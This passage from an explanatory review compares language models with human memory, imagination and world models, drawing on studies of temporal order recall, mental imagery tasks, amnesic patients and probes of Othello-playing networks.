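These findings would also fit other theories in which cues can fail. The tip-of-the-tongue experience is more specific evidence for separate keys. People can often tell that they know an answer before they can produce it, and their sense of knowing imperfectly predicts whether they will recognise the answer later. A system with separate keys can detect a match without retrieving the content. Many standard models of memory cannot do this, because they compare the cue with the content itself.

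How neurons might carry out the computation remains an open question. Attention has nearly perfect access to everything in the context window, whereas people forget things and reconstruct memories. The brain also gradually consolidates episodic memories from the hippocampus into lasting knowledge in the neocortex (*Perspective*, 2026), and attention does nothing comparable. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, warn against calling part of a model an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval. Gershman and colleagues' comparison makes it plausible that brains and models find memories in a similar way, but this doesn't mean they have the same kind of memory.

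### Which passage came first

If the context window holds something like episodic memory, a model should be able to tell when events in it happened as well as what they were. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, using Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They used the reading site Goodreads to recruit 97 people who had finished the novel within the past 30 days and could answer at least three of four questions about its plot. Each person saw about ten pairs of 50-word passages and said which passage in each pair came first.

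The models were the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The researchers put the entire novel into the context window, followed by the two passages and the question. They had removed chapter numbers, dates and other explicit markers of order.

People and models both did little better than guessing when the passages were close together in the book, and both became more accurate as the distance grew. For passages far apart, the models reached 70% accuracy or more. The smaller model's results did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance. The larger model did better than the readers only for passages between 16,000 and 24,000 words apart.

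A model could do this task by working out the order from the plot, since a murder has to come before its solution, or by using some record of when each passage occurred. To test which method the models used, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks, which destroyed the plot but left the wording intact. They made four shuffled versions and tested the models on 600 pairs from each. Accuracy barely changed and the distance effect remained, so the models did not depend on the plot. The models were probably not relying on having seen the novel in training either, because they almost certainly had not trained on the shuffled versions.

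The team then looked for this record of position in the models' attention heads. They gave the models a long sequence of random nouns, which had no story, and searched each head's activations for a direction that tracked position in the sequence. They checked whether the same direction also tracked the order of passages in the shuffled novels and in a transcript of the House of Commons. A head counted as reinstating time only if the signal was present both when the model first read a passage and when the passage came up again in the question. In each model, one head showed this far more strongly than the others. When a passage reappears, this head attends to its first occurrence and retrieves a signal of roughly how far into the text that was.

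The signal got stronger when the researchers switched off the smaller model's built-in mechanism for marking the positions of tokens, which language models usually have. This suggests that the signal wasn't simply a by-product of that mechanism. A version of the model with random weights had almost no such signal, so the model must have acquired it in training.

Removing the time signal from this one head while the model read the question's two passages cut accuracy by 10% to 15%, to near chance. In the smaller model, no other head had this effect. Amplifying the signal raised accuracy, by up to 9% in the smaller model at 1.75 times the normal strength. In smaller tests, two models from other developers also had a single dominant head. Removing it lowered one model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and the other's from 65% to 60%.

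These results contradict the claim that models have no structured recollection of what happened when, at least for text in the context window. We can conclude much less about people, because nobody has asked them to read a shuffled novel, so the readers may have relied on the plot, a sense of time or both. The models did no better than the readers, even though they had every word available as they answered and the readers had finished the book up to a month earlier. A possible explanation is that the models' time signal is too coarse to separate neighbouring passages, however well they have stored the wording. A system with a search tool could look up both passages and answer correctly every time, but it would be finding the order in a document, as a reader could by opening the book.

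### Ten memory tests

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, compared people and models on a wider range of tasks. They wanted models that could stand in for human users. For example, a model could play a student to test a teaching assistant, but it would be unrealistic if it never forgot anything. Fifty native English speakers in the United States took up to ten tests in a session of at most an hour. Nine models took the same tests, ranging from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both leading models in early 2026.

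Five of the tests used short sequences. Participants repeated digits forwards or backwards, matched letters to ones shown a few steps earlier, kept track of which city various people had moved to, and judged whether a word had already appeared. In the others, they studied a passage, story, map or set of crafting recipes. After it disappeared, they answered questions about it or retold the story.

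The models scored close to the maximum on all ten. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated sequences of up to 20 without a mistake. Model size and step-by-step reasoning before answering made little difference.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models forget. They scaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and defined human-likeness as 1 minus the distance between the people's scores and the models'. For example, if every person managed 7 digits, every model managed 20, and possible scores ran from 0 to 20, the distance would be 13/20 and the human-likeness 0.35. Telling a model to imitate a person in a psychology experiment did not change its human-likeness on the digit test. Adding a reminder that people have limited memory raised the human-likeness of a few models on that test, but had little effect on most of the other tests.

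Limiting what the models could store worked better. The researchers gave each model a memory with room for four labelled entries, because psychologists often put the capacity of human working memory at about four chunks. The model read the material, wrote its four entries and then answered from those alone. On the digit test, this raised one model's human-likeness by 0.61, which would close almost the entire gap in the made-up figures above. The gains were less consistent on tests of longer texts. For questions about a factual passage, the limit raised one small model's human-likeness by 0.29 but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because a capable model can fit most of a 600-word passage into four good summaries.

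Even when their scores matched people's, the models forgot differently. People who got one digit wrong also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. For models with the four-entry limit, the figure was 94%, because they tended to reproduce the start of the sequence and leave off the rest. Models that had only been reminded of human limits got the next digit wrong 56% of the time. They usually gave a sequence of the right length with one or two digits changed, which people rarely do. A similar total score is therefore weak evidence of a similar memory. The same caution applies to the distance effect in the experiment with the novel, where the researchers know what produced it in the models but not in the readers.

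These tests show that models are far better than people at keeping material exactly as they received it, as long as it stays in the context window. They don't show that models have better episodic memory. Most measure working memory, none involves a delay of more than an hour, and they barely test memory for where or when anything happened. By Tulving's later standards, repeating digits does not test episodic memory at all.

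### Lasting memory and continual learning

That condition matters because most conversations and projects eventually exceed the context window. Salehjahromi and colleagues describe how, in 2026, whatever no longer fits has to be kept in an external store unless developers train the model further or edit its weights directly.

One response is to make the window so large that nothing has to leave it. At 5,000 tokens of conversation a day, a window of 512,000 tokens would last a little over three months, and an agent working on software can fill it much faster. Longer windows also require much more computation, since attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Another response is to keep everything in an external store and retrieve it as needed. Pink and colleagues argue that neither is enough for an agent that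 works for years. They want a system that moves episodes from the window into a store, brings them back when they are relevant, and periodically trains the model on them so that it also learns general lessons.

That last step corresponds to consolidation in the brain, and it is the hardest. Developers have three main ways to put new information into the weights:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on new examples. It needs a whole dataset, so it cannot learn from something that happened once.
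- **Knowledge editing** finds the weights that most affect a particular fact and changes them. A single edit can work well, but a series of edits can interfere with each other and damage other knowledge. A model edited to say that someone now lives in Leiden may also fail to work out that she lives in the Netherlands.
- **Context distillation** records what the model writes when it has a text in its window, and then trains a copy to write the same thing without the text. This can preserve particular details, but Pink and colleagues judge that it loses the context in which the model acquired them.

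These difficulties stem from a conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones, which brains face as well. Salehjahromi and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet delete a single memory from a brain or a model without affecting related knowledge. Wang and colleagues list recent experimental systems that try to address the problem. Some update a small part of their own weights, and others organise records of past work so that an agent can reuse them. In ordinary use, though, a system remembers by storing text and rereading it.

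Stored text can do a lot of what episodic memory does for people. An agent whose notes say that a repair failed on Monday because a file was missing can avoid repeating the mistake on Thursday. But the note would have the same effect if a different agent had written it, or if the repair had never happened. An agent reading its notes is much like someone who finds an old diary entry about a day they have completely forgotten. They learn what they did, and may have no reason to doubt it, but they don't remember doing it. Some people with amnesia know facts about their own lives in this way.

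### Which parts of episodic memory models have

By Tulving's 1972 definition, a model has a kind of episodic memory for whatever is in its context window. It stores particular events after one exposure, keeps them apart and has some record of their order. For an agent, these events can include its own actions, such as running a search or deleting a file, as well as events it reads about. Within the window, models remember more than people do, and more exactly, though the two Llama models were no better than human readers at judging the order of neighbouring passages.

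The model itself has no way to make such memories last. The system around it can save them but loses most of the context, and neither the model nor the system reliably turns single experiences into general knowledge. This is a serious practical limitation, but it comes from how developers currently build these systems, and they are trying to remove it.

The remaining difference is re-experiencing. Salehjahromi and colleagues state that language models do not possess "lived episodic memory", defined as memory of personally experienced events with their sensory and emotional context. Few people would disagree, but the claim follows largely from the definition, and no experiment described here tests it. The models scored well, but neither good nor poor scores would show whether they re-experience anything. Renoult and Rugg mention people with parietal lobe damage who judge their memories as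 accurately as before but with less confidence. This suggests that even in humans, retrieving an event is partly separate from the sense of recollecting it.

If episodic memory means only a usable record of particular events, language models have it within the context window, and systems built on them have a cruder version beyond it. Anyone who argues that models lack understanding because their memory differs from people's has to rely on re-experiencing, and explain why someone who knows what happened, when and why would fail to understand it without reliving it.

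## Imagining scenes and events

The word "imagine" covers at least three abilities. The first is mental imagery, which is seeming to see something that is not present, such as a glass with nothing around it. The second is constructing a possible event, such as next Saturday's dinner with friends around the table. The third is counterfactual reasoning, such as working out whether a glass that broke on tiles would have survived on a carpet. This reasoning may or may not involve a mental picture.

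Everyday imagining often involves picturing objects, reasoning about alternatives and constructing scenes, but these are separate abilities. Some people with brain damage can do the first two but cannot put together a coherent scene. A claim that language models don't imagine therefore has to specify which ability they lack.

### Building the future from the past

In 1985 Tulving asked K.C., a patient with severe amnesia, what he might do the next day. K.C. could not answer and described his mind as "blank", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed an explanation, the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. They suggested that people remember an event by piecing it together from stored details, such as the people, the place and what happened, and that the same process can combine details from several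 events into one that has never happened. To imagine Saturday's dinner, a person might take the table from last week, a friend's laugh from a party and the cat from this morning.

The hypothesis explains why people with amnesia can lose the ability to imagine their future as well as to remember their past. It also suggests why human memory makes so many mistakes. According to *Time in mind*, a January 2026 review, a system suited to recombining memories flexibly is less suited to reproducing them exactly. A context window is suited to exact reproduction because it keeps every word unchanged.

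Schacter, Addis and colleagues (2012), in *The Future of Memory*, review brain-scanning experiments in which remembering past events and imagining future ones produced similar activity in a common network of regions, including the hippocampus. They also point out that the early experiments compared only remembered past events with imagined future ones, so the results could have reflected imagination in general rather than thinking about the future. When Addis's team later asked people to imagine events that might have happened in the past, the activity was nearly identical to that for imagined future events. The network seems to help people picture events whatever their date, although time may matter too, since people with Parkinson's disease had trouble imagining future events but not events with no particular date.

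Researchers disagree about what the hippocampus contributes to imagining scenes and events. Schacter and Addis emphasised its role in recombining details, while a rival theory holds that it supplies a spatial scene in which to place them. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, argue that recombination cannot explain why patients with hippocampal damage also have trouble finding their way around.

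Addis has since revised the hypothesis, and now regards memory and imagination as products of one process of simulation rather than treating memory as the basis of imagination. This process draws on general knowledge as well as remembered details. A language model has no lived events to draw on, so it could not imagine if imagining required them. But it may have plenty of material if general knowledge can supply most of what imagining needs.

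### Amnesic patients and the imaginary beach

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five men with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ served as controls. An examiner read out ten short cues, such as "Imagine you're lying on a white sandy beach in a beautiful tropical bay". Seven described commonplace settings and three described possible events in the person's own future. The men had to invent something new rather than recall a memory, and describe it in as much detail as they could. A card on the desk reminded them of the cue.

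The researchers combined several measures of each description into a richness score from 0 to 60. One measure, spatial coherence, came from statements that the men chose afterwards, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images".

| Measure | Patients | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.54 | 45.06 |
| Spatial references, such as "behind the bar" | 2.38 | 5.28 |
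| People, animals and objects mentioned | 4.94 | 6.49 |
| Spatial coherence | 0.10 | 3.68 |
| Sense of being there (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 3.65 |

The patients could think of things to put on the imagined beach but had much more trouble saying where those things were. They found the task no harder than the controls did, and felt just as present in the scenes they imagined. To test whether the patients were only failing to retrieve the right details, the researchers gave one of them photographs, sounds and smells that fitted the setting, but his scores did not improve.

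The study had only five patients, and the main scorer knew who they were. A second scorer who did not know gave similar scores, but checked only two people's descriptions. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* later reported a wider gap in richness with new patients, who scored 24.22 against 47.52 for controls. Mullally and Maguire add that amnesic patients could vividly imagine single objects, so the damage affected scenes but spared at least simple mental imagery.

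One of the original five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as the controls did despite dense amnesia, perhaps because some of his hippocampus still worked. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) examined whether P01 was an exception by testing Jon, who had also lost half the volume of both hippocampi but had been amnesic since childhood. Patients like Jon can construct scenes, but Mullally and Maguire suggest that they do so with effort, from general knowledge, and without truly visualising anything. If that is right, it is the closest human parallel to what a language model might do when asked to describe a beach.

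### Pictures or descriptions

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about the format of mental images. Stephen Kosslyn held that they are like pictures, with parts laid out like the parts of the object. Zenon Pylyshyn held that they are more like sentences describing how the parts are related.

A capital D turned 90 degrees to the left becomes a dome with a flat base, whether it is represented in a picture-like or a sentence-like format. In a picture-like format, the D is a pattern of filled cells on a grid, and turning it moves every cell to a new position. In a sentence-like format, the D is the description "a straight vertical line on the left, with a curve on the right joining its ends", and turning it means replacing "left" with "bottom", "right" with "top" and "vertical" with "horizontal".

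The best-known evidence that mental images are like pictures came from experiments on mental rotation. People took longer to decide that two drawings showed the same object when the angle between them was larger, as if they were turning one of them in their heads. Pylyshyn replied that people know how real objects turn and may imitate this when asked to imagine it, whatever format their mental images take. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, describe the debate as largely settled in favour of pictures for most people, but think that research on people who report no mental imagery has reopened it.

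Whether mental images are descriptions or pictures affects what a system trained on text would need in order to have them. If they are descriptions, the system can form and change them in much the same way as it handles other text. If they are pictures, it needs something that works like a picture. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, and a network might learn to use some of its activations in the same way, but it is less obvious why training on text would lead it to.

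### An umbrella from a D and a J

McCarty and Morales gave language models a task that psychologists had regarded as solvable only with picture-like images. Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah had introduced it in 1989. One item has three steps:

1. Imagine a capital letter D.
2. Rotate the figure 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital letter J to the bottom centre of the figure.

The answer is an umbrella, with the turned D as the canopy and the J as the handle. No single step reveals this, because neither letter suggests an umbrella until the two are arranged correctly.

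Since the original 12 items might have been in the models' training data, McCarty and Morales wrote 48 new ones. In one, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third o sits on top in the centre, and a v touches the bottom. People might see an ice cream, a bunch of balloons or a bouquet. Because many items had several reasonable answers, 376 people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the final figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales rated the answers too, and each final score was the average of the two sets of ratings.

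One hundred people answered 15 items each. They heard the instructions as recordings, which they could replay, and were not allowed to draw. The models received all 60 items as text.

| Participant | Mean score out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
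| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-Pro, all released in 2025, clearly beat the people. The lead of OpenAI's o3 is less certain. McCarty and Morales divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by their 18 comparisons with people, which gives 0.0028. The p-value for o3 was 0.0067, which is above that threshold, although they list o3 among the models that significantly outperformed people.

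GPT-5 scored higher the more it was set to reason before answering. Its score rose from 2.04 at the minimum setting to 2.53 at the low setting, 2.97 at the medium setting and 3.35 when set to reason at length. At the minimum setting, it did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

When o3 had to generate an image at each step and use it, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. The same procedure made no significant difference to two weaker models. Image generators are bad at assembling figures from parts, so o3 may have been working from faulty drawings, and a person would also do worse with someone else's wrong sketch in front of them. The results are therefore only weak evidence against the view that the task requires pictures.

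The four open models, whose weights anyone can download, all scored below the human average. Qwen 3 scored lowest. Qwen 3 VL, a related model trained on images as well as text, scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant.

People gave some version of "I don't know" 54 times in 1,500 answers, but the models never did. A model that always names an object may be guessing on the hardest items, and a guess looks the same as an answer it worked out.

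McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success:

- **Descriptions alone.** The model learned about shapes purely from text and works the answer out in a sentence-like format.
- **Descriptions informed by images.** Training on images taught the model facts about how things look that people rarely write down, but it stores and uses them in a sentence-like format.
- **Internal pictures.** The model forms and manipulates something picture-like.

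The researchers doubt that the models use internal pictures, because current models are poor at composing images, and they think the results seriously challenge the idea that the task requires a pictorial format. The benefit of longer reasoning fits this view, since a model can write out each change to the figure. But nobody looked inside the models to see what format they used, and the companies that make the successful ones do not publish their design details. The case that the models use descriptions alone is even weaker, because every model that beat the people can also process images, and none of the text-only models in the study did better than the people. Descriptions informed by images fit the scores best, though the open models may have scored lower because they were less capable in general.

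Some of the models' lead over people may also come from better short-term memory rather than imagery. A model that writes "flat base at the bottom, dome above" can reread those words for as long as they stay in its context window, but a person has to hold the turned D in mind while listening to the next instruction.

Even so, the experiment shows that success on this task is poor evidence of picture-like images. The human results also support this. The vividness people reported in their imagery did not predict their scores, and the one participant who reported no imagery came fifth out of 100. McCarty and Morales suggest that the task may depend on spatial imagery, a sense of how parts are arranged, which some researchers distinguish from imagery of what objects look like. For example, someone could know that the J hangs from the middle of the dome without picturing either shape.

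### Adding a space to a text model

In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) argue that a text model "never directly represents the space its words describe" because it handles everything as a string of symbols. They say it can only compensate by reasoning in words. They agree that spatial understanding doesn't require pictures, since people born blind develop it through touch and movement.

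Their remedy was to attach an "object workspace" to a small version of Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion weights. The workspace stores 37 numbers for each object. Thirty-two of them encode its outline, and the other five give its position, rotation and size:

p = (x, y, cos θ, sin θ, s)

Turning a D 90 degrees to the left changes cos θ and sin θ from (1, 0) to (0, 1). When an instruction moves an object, the model outputs a change, Δp, and the workspace adds it to the old values. Suppose a triangle starts at (−0.6, 0), a cup is at (0.2, 0), and the instruction is to move the triangle 0.8 to the right. The model should output a change of 0.8 in x, which puts the triangle at (0.2, 0), inside the cup.

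A capable model could also get this answer by adding −0.6 and 0.8 in words and ignoring the workspace. To prevent that, Magnan and Kozlowski blocked the model's access to all earlier text when it had to answer, leaving it only the question and the final state of the workspace.

On 300 new problems, the modified model answered 71% correctly. When the researchers replaced the contents of the workspace just before the answer, accuracy fell to 38% with zeros and 36% with random numbers. The same replacements lowered accuracy on questions about relative position from 98% to between 54% and 57%. The model could also lay out a scene from a description without coordinates, such as one that says only which objects are to the left of others. It answered all 200 questions about such scenes correctly, but did no better than guessing when the workspace held zeros or random numbers.

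These results show that a language model can learn to build a simple two-dimensional scene and read answers from it, but not that an ordinary model has no spatial representation. The modified model was bound to fail without its workspace because the researchers had blocked the only other source of the answer. To test whether an ordinary model lacks a spatial representation, they would need to give the original model the same problems with the text in view, and they did not report doing so.

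One of Magnan and Kozlowski's findings counts against a strong version of the claim. They trained the model to match 2,840 nouns to about 50 basic outlines, and held back 32 other nouns with similar shapes, including "umbrella" and "croissant". The trained model chose the right outline for 74% of the new nouns, compared with 98% of the ones it had trained on. They attribute this to information about shape that the original model had already picked up from text. The trained model couldn't produce a heart or a spoon, because no outline in its library resembled them. Whether ordinary models also keep track of spatial layouts is part of the wider question of whether they contain world models.

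### Counterfactuals without scenes

In discussing counterfactuals, an article in Scientific American claims that a model "is not imagining anything". If "imagining" means consciously picturing an alternative, that may well be true, though the quality of the model's answers would not settle it. But the article's conclusion is about reasoning. It says the process behind the answers is "not an understanding of how events produce outcomes", and a lack of conscious pictures would not establish that.

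Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, gave six people with amnesia and hippocampal damage and ten controls a story about a man called Noel, who was in a plane crash with a pilot friend. The story contained ten events that could have changed the outcome and two that could not. The participants made up two alternative versions of the day, each starting from a single changed event. Every version from both groups was coherent, logical and new. When given a list of changes, the patients picked out an average of 9.0 of the ten that mattered, and the controls 9.5.

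Yet the patients' scenes were fragmented, averaging −0.06 for spatial coherence while they made up their alternatives, compared with 2.97 for the controls. This affected their choices a little. When asked which changes Noel would have dwelt on, both groups chose 3.0 of the five that other people rarely pictured as scenes. Of the five that people usually pictured this way, the patients chose only 1.5, while the controls chose 2.7.

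The tasks were easy, with both groups scoring close to the maximum, and the story was about someone else. The researchers could not test counterfactuals about the patients' own lives because the patients remembered too little of them. Within these limits, the experiment shows that people can work out what would have happened otherwise without constructing a coherent scene. So even if a language model constructs no scenes, that would not prove that its counterfactuals are empty.

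Unlike any model, the patients had years of ordinary experience before their injuries, and they may have relied on what it had taught them about causes. A model would have to get that knowledge from text or other training data. We can judge whether it has by how it handles alternatives that people have not already written about. The 48 new items in the umbrella task are some evidence that leading models can follow unfamiliar changes through to a result, since no stock phrase connects a D and a J with an umbrella. But rotating letters involves geometry, not causes. On causes, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite poor results with unfamiliar relationships. These results are better evidence for their view than the absence of mental pictures, though such results can change from one model to the next.

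## Whether language models contain a working model of the world

Someone who reads that a cat has pushed a glass to the edge of a table can store a record of where the glass is, update the record when the story moves the glass, and run the scene forward to predict what will happen next. Critics who say that language models don't simulate the world usually mean that they can't run a scene forward. However, much of the evidence concerns storing and updating, and a network could keep a perfect record of a scene without being able to predict what happens next.

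### What counts as a world model

Researchers use "world model" for everything from common sense to the planning software in a robot. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experiments can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the network's input is a camera image, and its output controls the motors. Most details of the room don't matter to the robot, but its position on a floor plan does. The network contains a world model if a simple function can read that position from its activations:

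g(activations) = φ(room)

Here φ reduces the real room to a position on the floor plan, and g is a probe that reads the same position from the network. To keep the probe from computing the answer itself, researchers often require it to be linear, meaning it only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add some terms for separating interesting cases from trivial ones:

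- A world model is **learned** if an equally simple function could not read it straight from the input.
- It is **emergent** if such a function could not read it from the output either. A network trained to report a robot's position will obviously represent that position.
- It is **causal** if changing it changes the output in the way one would expect.
- It is **local** if it works only for some kinds of input.

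Meeting the "learned" condition takes more than finding a representation of the world in a language model's activations. Researchers have found a rough map of the world's geography there, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain something similar. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the models learned the map.

The definition concerns how a system works, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves in a table and still have no model of the game. The definition also covers only the current state of the world, so a network can meet it without being able to work out the results of an action. The three researchers leave that ability to future work.

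### How people predict what will fall

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people run scenes forward with an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. It starts with a rough three-dimensional layout, applies simple physical rules over a short interval, and repeats. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Time*, write the central step as

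Xₜ₊₁ = τ(Xₜ) + noise

where X is the state of the scene (such as the positions of the objects) and τ is the set of rules that turns one state into the next. Turning the result into a picture is optional, so this kind of simulation need not involve mental imagery.

Battaglia and colleagues' model includes noise because people see positions imprecisely and can't rule out a bump or a draught. The engine runs the scene several times with slightly different positions and forces, and its answer summarises the outcomes.

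They showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. They then ran the same towers through physics software, shifting the blocks by about a fifth of their shorter side and adding forces no stronger than a light tap. The proportion of blocks that fell correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. When the software used the exact positions and no extra forces, the correlation was only 0.64. One tower would have stood, but it was so finely balanced that almost any small change would have brought it down. The simulation with shifted blocks and added forces predicted that it would collapse, and people rated it among the least stable.

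A match this close is good evidence for the theory, but people could reach similar answers in another way. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes an older view that people learn rules from experience and apply them to similar scenes. On this view, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table will expect a half-supported plate to fall too. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations on many tasks, but points out that sufficiently general rules might produce the same predictions.

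People probably use both simulation and shortcut rules. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory in which people choose the method that best balances expected benefit against mental effort. People may also use a rule for the easy part of a problem and simulate the rest. If so, finding shortcuts in a language model does not by itself show that it differs from a person.

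### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

A language model's internal record of the world is hard to check when its training text describes so much of the world. Board games avoid this problem because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

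Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and each game was a list of these tokens. The model was given no information that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours or that discs change colour. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version on data that excluded games opening on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games that weren't in its training data, so memorising games can't explain its accuracy.

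They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. These probes were non-linear, so they could do some calculation of their own. Linear probes got at least 20% wrong, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler explanation. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, whereas the earlier probes had looked for black and white discs.

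| What the probe looks for | Type of probe | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common contents of a square at that point in the game would score 61.8%. The first row shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks something. The network may store it in a form nobody has thought to look for.

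A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the board, so both teams also edited the network's record of the board to see whether its predicted next move changed. Suppose a player has a disc at C4, the opponent has one at D4, and E4 is empty. The player can move to E4 because that traps the disc at D4. If researchers change the network's record of D4 from "yours" to "mine", that line has nothing left to trap. A network that uses this record should then stop predicting E4, unless another line makes the move legal.

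Li, Hopkins and colleagues tried 1,000 edits of this kind and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors, so the network was not just recalling positions from its training. Nanda and colleagues achieved a similar result by adding a single direction to the activations:

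new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine"

where α sets the strength of the change.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets the conditions for a world model. It is learned, because the list of moves shows which squares have discs but not what colour those discs are now. It is emergent, because different boards can allow the same legal moves, so the board cannot be worked out from the output alone. It is causal, because editing it changes which moves the model predicts.

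An ordinary Othello program keeps one board and changes it after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves and it has only eight. Instead, it has to work out the current board from the list of moves in a few parallel steps. They found that the network also represents which discs have just changed colour, but they didn't find out how it combines this with its other information about the board.

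The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does, either. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when the board is crowded and most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board changed its predictions even late in the game, which suggests that the network combines a world model with shortcuts.

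None of this shows that Othello-GPT simulates future moves. It predicts one move at a time, and training on random games did not reward predicting the opponent's replies in advance.

### Other models and other rules

Othello-GPT was a single small network, so its internal representation of the board might have been a quirk of its training. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and the features they learned were very similar.

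Real text is also more varied than the record of one game. A language model's training text may describe a falling glass in a physics textbook, a cartoon and a story set on a space station, and different rules apply in each. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied a simple version of this problem by training networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear.

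The networks used a shared representation of the board across games. When the researchers edited a network's representation of the board in one game using directions found for the other, the edits worked almost as well as with that game's own directions. They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the tokens for the squares scrambled. The network represented the two boards in the same way except for a rotation, so it had learned the structure of the game and not just which tokens go together.

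The same opening moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. For ordinary Othello and the variant with limited colour changes, the researchers traced the network's choice of rules to a small circuit in its middle layers. Among moves legal in only one of these games, those legal in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the network's probability. Steering the circuit could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. The network therefore keeps a shared record of the board and a separate signal for which rules apply.

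When a long list of moves fit both ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear, the network tracked the board under the more likely, ordinary rules and lost much of its information about the variant board. Such lists are extremely rare in training because the two games soon look very different. On these lists, a probe for ordinary Othello read the board with about 99% accuracy, while a probe for the variant reached only about 67%. A language model might similarly track ordinary situations well and lose track when a story follows unusual rules, although nobody has shown that this result extends to stories.

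### What a model falls back on when it learns something new

Astronomers could predict the planets' paths before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later found laws that explained the ellipses and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks trained to predict make the same step from prediction to explanation. Its test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a network generalises from a small amount of new information. Although it is called a probe, it doesn't read the network's activations.

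For Othello, the test works as follows:

1. Give each board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a small set of games with these labels.
3. Ask it to label games it has not seen.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare its answers for pairs of games.

Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. If the network has learned to think of a game in terms of its board, or more exactly if its learning depends on the board, it should give those games the same label. It should also be able to give different boards different labels. The two scores are

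respects state = how often answers agree when the boards are the same

distinguishes state = 1 − how often answers agree when the boards differ

Vafa and colleagues report both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested several network designs, including Mamba and the transformer, which most language models use. They compared networks that had learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random weights.

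| Network | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
| --- | --- | --- |
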